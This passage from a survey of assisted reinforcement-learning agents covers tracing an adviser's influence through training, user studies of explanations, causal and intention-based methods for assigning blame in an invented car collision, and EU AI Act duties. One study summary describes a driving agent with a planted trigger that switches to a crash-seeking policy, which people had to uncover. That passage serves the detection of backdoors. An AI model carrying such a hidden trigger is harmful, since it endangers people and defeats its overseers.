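After correcting for fluency, Nautiyal measured how often a method ranked a response with the habit above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Gradient direction scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, and gradient size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. With a new set of responses from the same model in the second run, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is compatible with chance. A researcher with only one run and one set of responses could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about either method.

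Nautiyal found that the gradient of the word "QZXBT" alone pointed partly in the same direction as the target in every run where the target came from real responses. When the target came from an artificial response, the similarity was near zero or negative. Scoring individual words may therefore work better than scoring whole responses, though it hasn't yet identified the responses that taught a habit.

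The test is strong evidence against trusting a gradient score that nobody has compared with gradient size, but weaker evidence against the other methods described here. Nautiyal did not test RL-IF. The method of Hu and colleagues appeared only as the rule based on recent responses, which scored zero because the bonus had ended long before. This confirms that the method cannot reach early lessons, but does not show that it fails within a round. The problem with gradient size also depends on how GRPO scales rewards and may be different under PPO. The test used one small model and one artificial word. Real advice may be harder to trace, because it can affect many actions and need not resemble the behaviour it causes.

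### Whether anyone has traced a named adviser

None of these studies has traced advice from a named adviser to a later action. Hu, Liu and their colleagues scored records of the agent's own experience, and Nautiyal's "adviser" was a program that gave bonuses.

The closest work concerns a reward model that learns from people's choices between two answers from a language model. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) traced the influence of individual choices on the reward model. Human reviewers judged that 47 of the 100 choices the method flagged in a public dataset were mislabelled. In a simulation, the researchers also used the influence scores to bring a non-expert's judgements closer to an expert's.

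Grouping such scores by person would be simple if the dataset included names. But the tracing covers only a fixed set of choices and stops at the reward model. To connect Bob's choice to something the language model later wrote, an investigator would also have to trace the choice's effect through reinforcement learning, where the data change with the policy.

On present evidence, nobody can reliably tell from the trained policy how much a single tip contributed to a later action. Measuring an adviser's total effect is more realistic, because removing everything that person supplied is more likely to produce a change larger than the noise. Nautiyal's retraining check detected the effect of the rewarded responses in all three runs.

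Such a check is possible only if the training log records which adviser supplied each item. The log should also contain the experiences themselves. Nautiyal's logs stored only hashes, short codes from which the text cannot be reconstructed, so the response-by-response test had to use newly generated responses instead of the ones that had trained the model.

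## Whether explanations help people understand and predict agents

A faithful explanation is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. To test whether explanations help, researchers show people an agent, with or without an explanation, and ask them to describe its motives, predict its actions or find its faults. Many also ask how satisfied people are with the explanation and how much they trust the agent. These ratings are easier to collect, but they often don't match the test results.

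### Describing an agent and predicting it

Anderson and colleagues ran an early controlled test in 2019 with 124 people who had never taken an AI course. At 14 points in a simple strategy game, the agent had to attack one of four targets. Participants predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group got no explanation. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game the agent's network is most sensitive to. A third saw bars showing the separate rewards the agent expected, such as those for damaging enemies or friends. A fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

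At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored clearly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). With the groups pooled, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than people who hadn't (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

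The bars also helped a few people notice that the agent expected penalties for hurting its own side even when it attacked an enemy. This expectation was left over from training, when random exploration had sometimes made the agent attack friends. Only eight participants mentioned it, and all eight had seen the bars. An adviser's bonus can leave a similar trace in the Q-values, so this is modest evidence that people can spot such traces, though most will miss them.

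People's predictions of the agent's actions showed no such benefit. Accuracy depended mainly on the situation, and no group improved as the game went on. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with none predicted best. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen, and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. People without explanations could rely on a simple guess, such as that the agent would attack the weakest enemy.

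In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether people could tell which of two rewards an agent prioritized. They trained agents with different priorities in a driving game and in Pac-Man. After exclusions, the first experiment had 127 participants and the second had 159. Some participants saw reward bars and others didn't. Within each of these groups, some saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, which picks situations where the choice of action matters most, and others saw moments chosen at random.

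Reward bars improved accuracy in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only for people who didn't see the bars. Combining the two was no better overall than showing the bars for random moments, though it may have helped when an agent valued two things almost equally. For a driving agent that valued speed only a little more than changing lanes, people who saw both were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw the bars with random moments and 18% to 26% for those without bars. The difference between 55% and 44% could be due to chance.

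Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this task suited the bars unusually well, because the bars show almost exactly what participants were asked about. The groups with bars also saw still images while the other groups saw videos, so the bars were not the only difference between the groups.

### Working out the goal

Identifying an agent's overall goal is harder. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of single decisions and asked which goal the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

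| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People who saw the forecast of rewards identified agents' goals better than chance, mainly because of the agent whose goal was to lose a life. Its rewards were the only negative ones, so the minus sign was enough to identify it, and people were right about it 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

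These results limit the case for explaining an action by what the agent expects. Most people learned little about the goal from a forecast of how much reward would arrive and when. The bars used by Septon and colleagues identified each reward, which may be why they worked better.

People also judged their own understanding poorly. They were often highly overconfident, and among those who read a sentence about the next action, more confident people were less accurate. For all four explanations, how well people thought they understood was unrelated to how often they were right.

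### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

Some studies rely on ratings alone. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) recruited 228 people and analysed the answers of 183, after excluding those who finished suspiciously fast. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, the usefulness of explanations that gave either a Q-value, such as −0.411, or a chance of success, such as 65.6%, as the reason for a robot's move. The 84 people with little or no knowledge of machine learning rated the chances of success 7.56 on average and the Q-values 1.94. The 22 self-described experts rated them 8.36 and 7.33.

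This is good evidence that beginners find raw Q-values useless, but it doesn't show that hearing a percentage helped them understand the robot better, because nobody had to predict what it would do. Participants also couldn't check the percentages, so a robot that reported the wrong ones might have received the same ratings.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether ratings can distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. The system was a pension calculator rather than a reinforcement learning agent. The 189 participants chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming US Social Security, and after each practice question the system showed them the best age. One group of 63 also received useful reasons, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group received empty reasons, for example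 that claiming at 70 brings this person the most benefits. A third group received no reasons. All three groups then took a test without help.

| | Useful reasons | Empty reasons | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error per choice, in years | 2.52 | 3.05 | 2.87 |

The group given useful reasons made significantly smaller errors than the group given empty ones (p = 0.0025). It also made smaller errors than the group given no reasons, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.073). It earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either group. The two groups given reasons were equally satisfied with the system, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference in their errors. For example, "The car braked because braking was the best action" is an empty explanation, but it might still satisfy passengers.

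High ratings for an explanation don't prove that people understand the agent, but ratings and understanding can rise together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people who received a new kind of explanation for a simulated search-and-rescue team answered questions about the team better than people who received an older kind, and also rated their explanations more highly.

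### Finding the cause of a failure

The largest measured benefit comes from a study of agents that fail. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, asked 70 people why agents in a Minecraft-like world could not make coffee properly. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. The control group of 33 saw a video and four snapshots. The other 37 also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot, showing how the world would have had to look for the agent to choose the right action. The researchers produced these pictures by training a network to infer the situation before an action from the action and its result.

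Participants had to name both the object and what had happened to it, which a guess would get right one time in 16.

| What the researchers changed | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the task didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a necessary object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

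People given pictures took no longer than those without, reported a lower workload and were more satisfied. They also trusted the agent more, which is less clearly good, because the agent had performed badly in every scenario.

The researchers trained each agent in a single unchanging world so that it would fail when something moved. This made the agent's expectations unusually definite, so a picture of them could nearly reveal the answer. Pictures from an agent trained in many different worlds might reveal less.

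Explanations can also let people investigate an agent's behavior themselves. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a system in which people use menus to describe a situation, such as a car starting in lane 1 and ending in lane 4, and then watch matching clips of the agent. They first tested with 40 people whether those without training in logic could use the system. About 90% of answers were correct on four of the six test questions.

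They then gave 13 graduate students a driving agent with a planted fault. A normal policy drove until the car was in lane 2 with another car alongside it on a particular side, and then a second policy took over and tried to crash. The students knew about the crashes and had to find the trigger. After watching two clips, they proposed triggers and then tested them. To test them, eight students used the menus and five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. On a scale from 0 to 3, the menu users' average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 during testing, while the clip watchers' fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Three of the five clip watchers had the right answer but abandoned it for a vaguer one. They complained that they couldn't call up the situations they needed to test their ideas.

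Thirteen people are too few for a reliable comparison, and the people who watched clips happened to start with better guesses. The task is still relevant to assisted agents, because a rule or shield also takes over from a policy when a condition holds, and finding the trigger means working out when that happens. But the students didn't have to say which of the two policies had chosen a particular action.

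### When a safety policy takes over

The *xSRL* studies come closer to addressing that question. Their agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker forced it to take bad actions. In some versions, a separate safety policy replaced any action whose estimated risk was too high. An action could therefore come from the trained policy, the attacker or the safety policy.

The researchers recruited 270 people, 30 for each combination of three explanations and three safety methods. Two of the methods used a separate safety policy, and the third trained one policy for both the task and safety. The first explanation gave the expected reward and risk at single moments, and the second was a graph that summarized the agent's behaviour. The third, called *xSRL*, added the reward and risk estimates to the graph. Where there was a separate safety policy, it also labelled each action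 as a task decision or a safety decision.

Participants said what the agent would probably do in a risky situation, why it had chosen an action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. The table shows the share of correct answers across all three questions.

| Explanation | Attacked agent without a safety method | Attacked agent with a safety method |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for single moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
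| Summary graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with estimates and labels | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The estimates and labels made no difference for agents without a safety method. For agents with one, they added about ten correct answers out of 270, which could easily be chance, and the paper reports no significance tests. One published figure also looks wrong. The summary graph's score for one of the safety methods is listed as 40.2%, but it would have to be about 68% to produce the 73.7% average.

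People understood agents with a safety method better than agents without one, whichever explanation they saw. The safety method changed what the agent did and how often it succeeded, and an agent that reliably steers away from danger may be easier to predict. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the claim by Bignold and colleagues that outside components make agents harder to understand.

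Of the questions used in these studies, the one about why the agent acted comes closest to testing whether participants could identify the source of an action. Its possible answers included pursuing the goal, avoiding a risky area and responding to the attack. But these motives don't identify a source, since both an override and a cautious trained policy avoid risk. The published scores also combine this question with the other two. For one safety method, the graph's labels correctly named the policy in control only 59.2% of the time, so a participant who believed them would often have been misled.

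### A robot that explains its questions to its teacher

In all these studies, people watched a finished agent. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, instead gave explanations to people who were teaching a simulated robot arm and tested whether their teaching improved.

The robot first learns from demonstrations, in which people tend to focus on some things and neglect others. A teacher might show it how to carry coffee safely past a laptop but not keep a consistent distance from a person nearby. The robot then shows the teacher two possible movements and asks which is better. When it explains its question, it first says which feature it is unsure about, here the distance to the person, and asks the teacher to focus on that.

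Twelve people each taught the robot under four conditions, with and without explanations and with two starting estimates of the reward. One estimate came straight from the demonstrations. The other kept what the robot had learned about well-taught features and discarded its guess about the neglected feature. The researchers told participants that the robot should learn to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and to stay away from the laptop and the person. After ten answers per task, the researchers measured how well the robot's preferred movements met these goals.

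Explanations and the better starting estimate each improved participants' teaching, as measured by the quality of the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. When questions came with explanations, participants also found them easier to answer, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload.

Participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.11), and their rankings of the four conditions showed no clear preference (p = 0.23). One participant liked knowing what to focus on, while another preferred to balance the features on their own. The explanations improved the teaching even though participants did not clearly prefer them, so measuring only preference would have understated their benefit.

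The effect was large, but the researchers had identified the neglected feature for the robot. A robot that had to identify it alone could direct the teacher's attention to the wrong feature. After giving an explanation, the robot also interprets the teacher's answer differently, because it assumes that the teacher considered only the named feature. Some of the gain may come from this assumption rather than from the teacher's understanding.

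Simulations also suggest that such explanations should eventually stop. When only one feature had been neglected, questions with explanations helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. The answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the others.

The main appeal of explanations for an assisted agent is that they come before the advice. The agent in the mountain-car trial probably attached many judgements to the wrong action, and a teacher who knows what the robot is asking about is less likely to be misunderstood. But Merker and colleagues measured only what the robot learned, not whether teachers could predict its later movements or tell which of their answers had led to a given movement.

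### The missing comparison

Only three of these studies involved outside influence on the agent. The agents in *xSRL* had an attacker and, in some versions, a safety policy. Amitai and colleagues planted a second policy, and the robot in the study by Merker and colleagues learned from a teacher. None of the three studies added or removed the help while keeping the task and policy the same, and then asked people where an action came from. The claim that help makes actions harder to understand is therefore untested. The decision trees for shields and the advice with reasons also lack user studies.

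Existing prediction tasks would be a good starting point for testing whether people understand agents that follow rules or advice. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants choose a game-playing agent's plan from a list, with or without small models of cause and effect. In *ReShap* (2026), participants work out an agent's action from a readable version of its policy, and rate their trust in a separate task. A test of assisted agents would also need to ask where an action came from, such as a rule or expert advice.

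Researchers could train one driving policy, freeze it, and use it in two versions of a system. In one, the policy would drive alone. In the other, it would sometimes follow an instructor's stored recommendations, and a shield would block unsafe actions. The system would log the policy's own choice at every step so that the researchers would know the right answers.

Each clip would stop just before a decision, and participants would predict the action. After seeing what the car did, they would say whether the action came from the policy, the instructor, the shield or some combination, and what the car would have done without help. The help should change the action in about half of the clips from the assisted version, so that participants couldn't score well by always answering "the policy". Both versions should face the same situations, and the researchers should report results separately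 for those where the help made no difference. The researchers could then tell whether the assisted car was harder to understand or merely behaved differently.

For each version, separate groups would receive no explanation, an empty one, reward bars or a record of sources. If Bignold and colleagues are right, people without an explanation should predict the assisted car less accurately than the unassisted one. If records help, the gap should shrink for people who see them. The researchers would collect ratings of satisfaction and trust last and report them separately. The test would need to be larger than most of the tests above. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about 350 people per group if each person answers one question, or fewer if each answers many.

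Advice given during training doesn't appear in such a log, so it would need a different version of the test. The researchers would have to train several agents with the advice and several without it, and compare how often each group took the action. Participants could then judge whether the advice had made the action more likely, and the researchers could check these judgements against the measured difference.

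## Who is responsible when an assisted agent causes harm

People may know which source produced an agent's action and still not know who is responsible for the harm it caused. One view is that accountability requires knowing the agent's inner reasons, because people judge deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm. Another is that it can rest on what the agent did, what else it could have done, and what difference that would have made. Several methods take the second approach and measure whether an agent behaved as if it were aiming at the harm, which actions caused the harm, and how much each action contributed.

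### A collision with three contributors

An invented collision shows how these methods work. A car approaches a crossing where a parked truck hides a pedestrian. The car's learned policy would slow down, but an instructor's rule, "keep your speed past parked vehicles", takes priority. The instructor stored it so that the car wouldn't hold up traffic. When the pedestrian steps out, the rule no longer applies, and the policy chooses to coast because it has learned to brake for pedestrians at low speed but coast past them at higher speed. The shield allows coasting because its world model assumes a dry road, on which the car could still stop in time if it braked one step later. But the road is icy, and the car hits the pedestrian.

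A good decision record would contain all of these steps. The people who may have to answer for the collision include the instructor, the designer who gave stored rules priority, the engineer who built the shield's world model, and the operator who sent the car out in frosty weather. The figures for this car below are invented too.

### Whether the car acted as if it wanted a collision

Reinforcement learning agents don't store their intentions explicitly, as some older AI programs do, so an investigator can't find them in the code. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues therefore look for evidence of intention in the agent's policy (*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, 2023). They use "intention" narrowly to mean a state of the world that the agent plans towards.

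Their method needs a model of the world and a set of reasonable policies for comparison. For each state before the collision, software calculates the highest and lowest collision probabilities that any of these policies could produce, P_max and P_min, and the probability under the agent's own policy, P_agent. Two measures follow:

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention-quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

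The scope of agency is how much influence the agent had over whether the collision happened. The intention-quotient is 0 if the agent did everything it could to avoid the collision and 1 if it did everything it could to bring it about. For a sequence of states, the method averages both measures, giving more weight to the intention-quotient in states where the agent had more influence.

Evidence of intention requires both a high scope and a high quotient. If ice makes a collision almost certain whatever the car does, a policy close to the most dangerous one is only weak evidence of intention. In their test case, Cano Córdoba and colleagues counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided the scope was at least 0.5. They treated all other results as inconclusive.

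The test case also involved a car, a pedestrian, a slippery road and a parked truck. The comparison excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, so that the car was not judged against one that barely drives. The result for the recorded collision was inconclusive, with a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18.

The program then generated similar collisions, five at a time, by varying the ice, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. It stopped when the averages crossed the thresholds or it reached 100 scenarios. The researchers compared three driving agents in this way.

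| Agent | Scenarios | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The three agents were almost impossible to tell apart from the recorded collision alone, so the extra scenarios clearly helped. This is good evidence that the method can separate policies that behave differently, but weaker evidence that it detects intention, because the comparison doesn't check the conclusions against what the agents had been trained to do. The result also depends on how the investigator defines the event. The published definition counts a collision whenever the car and pedestrian are within 5 metres along either axis of the map, presumably a misprint for both axes.

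An agent can have a high quotient without intending harm. If its only goal is to arrive quickly, it will behave much like the most dangerous policy wherever speed is dangerous. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that intention depends on an agent's beliefs, which its policy does not show, so they claim to offer only incomplete evidence of it.

Information about the agent's expectations could help here. Suppose the car had learned separate Q-values for speed and collisions. If the collision value for coasting was strongly negative but the speed value outweighed it, the car coasted despite predicting the risk. If the collision value was near zero, the car had not predicted the danger. The intention-quotient would be the same in both cases, but the designers would be responsible for different mistakes.

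### Whose intention the method measures

The method measures one policy, but an assisted car has more than one that could be measured. Suppose that, as the car nears the truck, the safest reasonable policy would never lead to a collision and the most dangerous one would lead to a collision 60% of the time. The scope of agency is the difference between these probabilities, 0.6.

| Policy measured | Collision probability | Intention-quotient |
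|---|---|---|
| The car as deployed, with rule and shield | 50% | 0.83 |
| The same car without the instructor's rule | 10% | 0.17 |

By the thresholds above, there is evidence that the deployed car intended the collision and that it would not have intended it without the rule. Neither figure measures the instructor's intention, which was to keep traffic moving. Reporting only the first figure could make a careless rule look like a malicious policy, and reporting only the second would leave out the rule that put the pedestrian at risk.

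An adviser who reacts during the drive creates a further difficulty, because the method treats the agent as the only one making choices and everyone else as part of the environment. It therefore represents the adviser's decisions only as probabilities. Cano Córdoba and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for studying a single agent. They leave aside "responsibility voids", cases in which a group should be accountable for an outcome that none of its members intended, and the collision at the crossing could well be one of these cases.

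Cano Córdoba and colleagues want to distinguish intended harm from negligent design and from accident, but even a quotient low enough to rule out intent is compatible with both negligence and accident. To tell those two apart, an investigator has to find out what the engineer knew about icy roads and whether anyone tested the shield on one, which means reading test reports and emails rather than examining the car's policy.

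### Which actions caused the collision

Actual causality is the study of what caused one particular outcome. It usually starts with the but-for test, under which an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that this test can give strange answers when agents react to earlier events.

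In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always takes the second if the water isn't already poisoned. The assassin uses the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Undoing the first poisoning would not save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. Under the but-for test, the cause is therefore a pair of actions, poisoning the water the first time and leaving it alone the second, though it seems odd to count leaving the water alone as part of the cause.

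A well-known definition by Halpern and Pearl avoids this by letting the investigator hold some actions fixed as they actually happened. But it gives the wrong answer in another example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who saw this poisons the wine. If the investigator holds the assassin's choice of wine fixed, the victim would have survived had the bodyguard put the antidote in the wine, so the definition counts the bodyguard's action as a cause of death. In fact, the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

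Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that takes such reactions into account. It starts with a smallest set of actions that would have to change to prevent the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the changed history. Otherwise it is a contingency, a condition under which the rest of the set counts as the cause. Under this definition, only the first poisoning is a cause in the first example, and only the assassin's action is in the second. This distinction matters for assisted agents because their parts also react to each other. In the collision, for instance, the policy would have braked if the rule had not kept the car's speed up.

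### Turning causes into degrees of responsibility

An older measure by Chockler and Halpern gives each agent a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. For each cause, the number of the agent's own actions in the cause is divided by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. The agent's degree of responsibility is the highest of these values. If preventing a collision had required changing one action by the policy and one by the shield, each would have a degree of ½.

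Under this measure, having a backup plan lowers an agent's responsibility. An assassin who would have poisoned the water at the second chance gets only ½, because the later action adds to k, while one with no backup plan gets 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this advantage by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of k. They also average over all the causes instead of taking the highest value, and they let the investigator choose how much weight each cause gets.

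Suppose an exact replay of the collision at the crossing shows that any one of four changes would have prevented it. The rule could have required the car to slow down or to stop at the truck, the policy could have braked, or the shield could have blocked coasting. The rule therefore had two better alternatives, while the policy and the shield had one each. The methods then give these degrees of responsibility.

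| Method | Rule | Policy | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value from any cause | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over causes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average over causes and better alternatives | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The values in the top row add up to 3 because each component could have prevented the collision on its own, and the values are not shares of a fixed total. The other rows divide responsibility between the components but give different amounts to the rule. The facts are the same in every row, so choosing between the rows requires deciding whether having more ways to prevent harm makes an agent more responsible for it.

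Triantafyllou and colleagues found similar shifts in a card game between two teams of two players. In one game that ended in a draw, they found 19 combinations of a cause, better actions and a contingency. The larger share of responsibility moved from one player to the other as the methods took more of this information into account. In a larger set of games, correcting the older definitions of a cause changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method, and an investigation may concern a game with a change this large.

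### Blame for deciding to use the help

The measures so far concern the actions taken during an event. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also measure how blameworthy it is to deploy one decision system rather than another. If a is the system that people deployed and a′ is the alternative, the blameworthiness of choosing a is

δ(a, a′) = max { 0, P(harm with a) − P(harm with a′) }

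Adding the instructor's rule raises the car's probability of a collision from 10% to 50%, so δ is 0.4. This figure applies to the people who decided to use the rule, whether or not a particular car hits anyone. Qi and colleagues then multiply δ by a discount factor if the deployed system saves money or effort. If the factor for shorter journeys were 0.5, the blameworthiness would fall to 0.2. The formula doesn't specify how large the discount for a shorter journey should be.

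For each error, they ask whether a human working alone would have made the same mistake and whether the AI had requested help. They tested this on a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and refers uncertain cases to a doctor. A stronger neural network took the doctor's place, so the counts below illustrate the method and don't measure how often real doctors err.

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
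|---|---|---|
| The doctor would have been right | 73 | The AI and the designer of the referral mechanism |
| The doctor would also have been wrong, and the AI did not ask for help | 83 | The AI and the designer of the referral mechanism |
| The doctor was also wrong, after the AI asked for help | 2 | The doctor |

Qi and colleagues hold the AI and the designer responsible in the 83 cases even though asking for help would not have changed the outcome, because they think a trustworthy system has a duty to always consider asking. By the same reasoning, if the car should have handed control to a human driver when the truck blocked its view, the designer of the handover would be responsible even if the driver would also have hit the pedestrian.

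This matches the intuition that people should answer for neglecting a safeguard even when the safeguard would have failed. But assigning responsibility to "the AI" doesn't help an injured person, because a program can't pay compensation or answer for its actions. In all but two of the 158 errors, the designer is the only person the method identifies. Qi and colleagues also leave sequences of decisions to future work, although driving involves them.

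### Following one action through later ones

Changing an early action changes what everyone does afterwards. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the effect of such a change between the agents who act later and the environment. In its main example, a simulated clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at one step, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. The method attributes 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition.

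Under the rule, 50 out of 100 such approaches to the truck end in a collision, compared with 10 without it. If every car that collides after slowing down would also have collided at full speed, slowing down would have prevented 40 of the 50 collisions, or 80%.

To isolate the later agents' part of this effect, the method keeps the car at its actual speed but has the other components act as they would have if it had slowed down. In this example, the policy would have braked. Suppose that braking at full speed prevents the collision 30% of the time. Then 30 of the 80 percentage points come from the policy's response, and the other 50 come from the car's lower speed on the ice.

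The order of these calculations matters. Suppose that slowing down would have prevented the collision 40% of the time if the policy had still coasted. Adding this to the 30% for braking gives 70%, which is less than the total because slowing down and braking work better together. The method therefore measures the environment's part with the later responses in place, so that the two parts add up to the total.

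It then uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, to divide the later agents' part between them. The formula considers every order in which the agents' responses could be added and averages how much each one contributes. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- An agent that contributes nothing gets nothing.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal shares.
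- An agent's share depends only on its own contributions and never falls when they rise.

At the crossing, the policy gets all 30 points and the shield gets none, because the shield would have left the policy's choice alone whether or not the car had slowed down. The shield's engineer may still be responsible, because the calculation divides only the effect of changing the rule, and the shield's failure to block coasting is a separate action with its own effect.

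Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest combining such divisions with what each person could have foreseen. A clinician who has never worked with the AI may not be able to predict its responses, and would then bear 73.5% of the blame for the action rather than all of it. An instructor who could foresee the car's higher speed but not the policy's response would bear 50 of the 80 points, or 62.5%. The division does not determine who should be held responsible for the remaining 37.5%. An obvious candidate is the designer who let stored rules override the policy, and who should have tested how the policy behaves at speeds it didn't choose.

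Another result from the sepsis simulation shows why causal shares need this kind of judgement. The method attributed less of the later agents' effect to the clinician as the clinician's trust in the AI increased, and none to a clinician who never overrode the AI. This accurately describes who was making the decisions, but a supervisor who has stopped checking may be the person who most needs to answer for what happened.

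### What the calculations assume about the world

All these figures require a model of what would have happened otherwise. The 80% above assumes that slowing down never causes a collision that full speed would have avoided. But the collision rates would be the same if the 10 cars that collide after slowing down were different from the 50 that collide at full speed. Slowing down would then have prevented all 50 collisions and caused the other 10. Test drives alone can't show which case is true, since each car passes the truck only once and at one speed.

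The 2024 method relies on a related assumption, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that such assumptions are often violated in practice. When the assumption is in doubt, the paper suggests reporting a range, which here would be 80% to 100%. That may be narrow enough for a court, but in other cases the range could run from almost no effect to a decisive one.

The world model can also be wrong. An investigator who reused the shield's model, in which the road was dry, would repeat the error that contributed to the collision, conclude that coasting had been safe, and clear both the policy and the shield. Someone other than the shield's builder should check the model, ideally against measurements from the scene.

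Modelling choices also determine who can be assigned responsibility. Under the but-for test, the pedestrian also caused the collision, because it would not have happened if the pedestrian had waited. The calculations above give the pedestrian no share only because the model treats pedestrians as part of the environment. That choice reflects a view about who has to watch out for whom, and a causal calculation cannot provide that view.

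Qi and colleagues make the related criticism that Shapley shares may assign more blame to an agent that contributes more to a task, even if it did the work properly. A shield that makes thousands of sound decisions should not bear more blame than an instructor who wrote one reckless rule just because the shield was more active.

A component's causal share of the harm therefore doesn't determine its manufacturer's share of legal liability. Negligence law generally asks whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and strict product liability asks whether a product was defective and caused the damage. Causation matters under both, but a court can hold a manufacturer fully liable even if its component contributed only a quarter of the effect. Neither claim normally requires proof of the car's goal. The agent's internal reasons matter more for finding and fixing the fault, and for deciding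 whether its designers should have foreseen the danger.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. According to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, one reason for the law is the difficulty of finding out why an AI system made a decision, which can make it hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly. The Act therefore places duties on the companies that build and use high-risk systems. Three of these duties are directly relevant to assisted agents.

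| Duty | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system |
| Explanation (Article 86) | People significantly affected by certain decisions can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were |

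The duties on logging and oversight don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), partly because technical standards were late. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment and credit now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12 and 14.

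Even then, these duties will not apply directly to the car. The amended Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts products in Section B of its first annex, including motor vehicles, from most of its requirements. The Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes certain vehicle rules.

The duties would matter for other assisted agents, such as one that controlled traffic lights as a safety component. It would need automatic logs and human oversight. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a log to distinguish the policy's choice from an adviser's rule or a shield's override. But a supervisor has to interpret the system's output and decide when to override it, which would be hard without that information. The right to an explanation would not apply, because Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, including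 road traffic.

That right could apply if a bank used an assisted agent to refuse someone a loan. The bank would then have to explain the agent's role and the main elements of the decision. If a rule written by a bank employee had determined the refusal, an explanation that mentioned only the learned policy would be hard to defend as "clear and meaningful", as Article 86 requires. The article does not explicitly require the bank to trace the policy's preferences back to advice given during training, and nobody can yet do so reliably.

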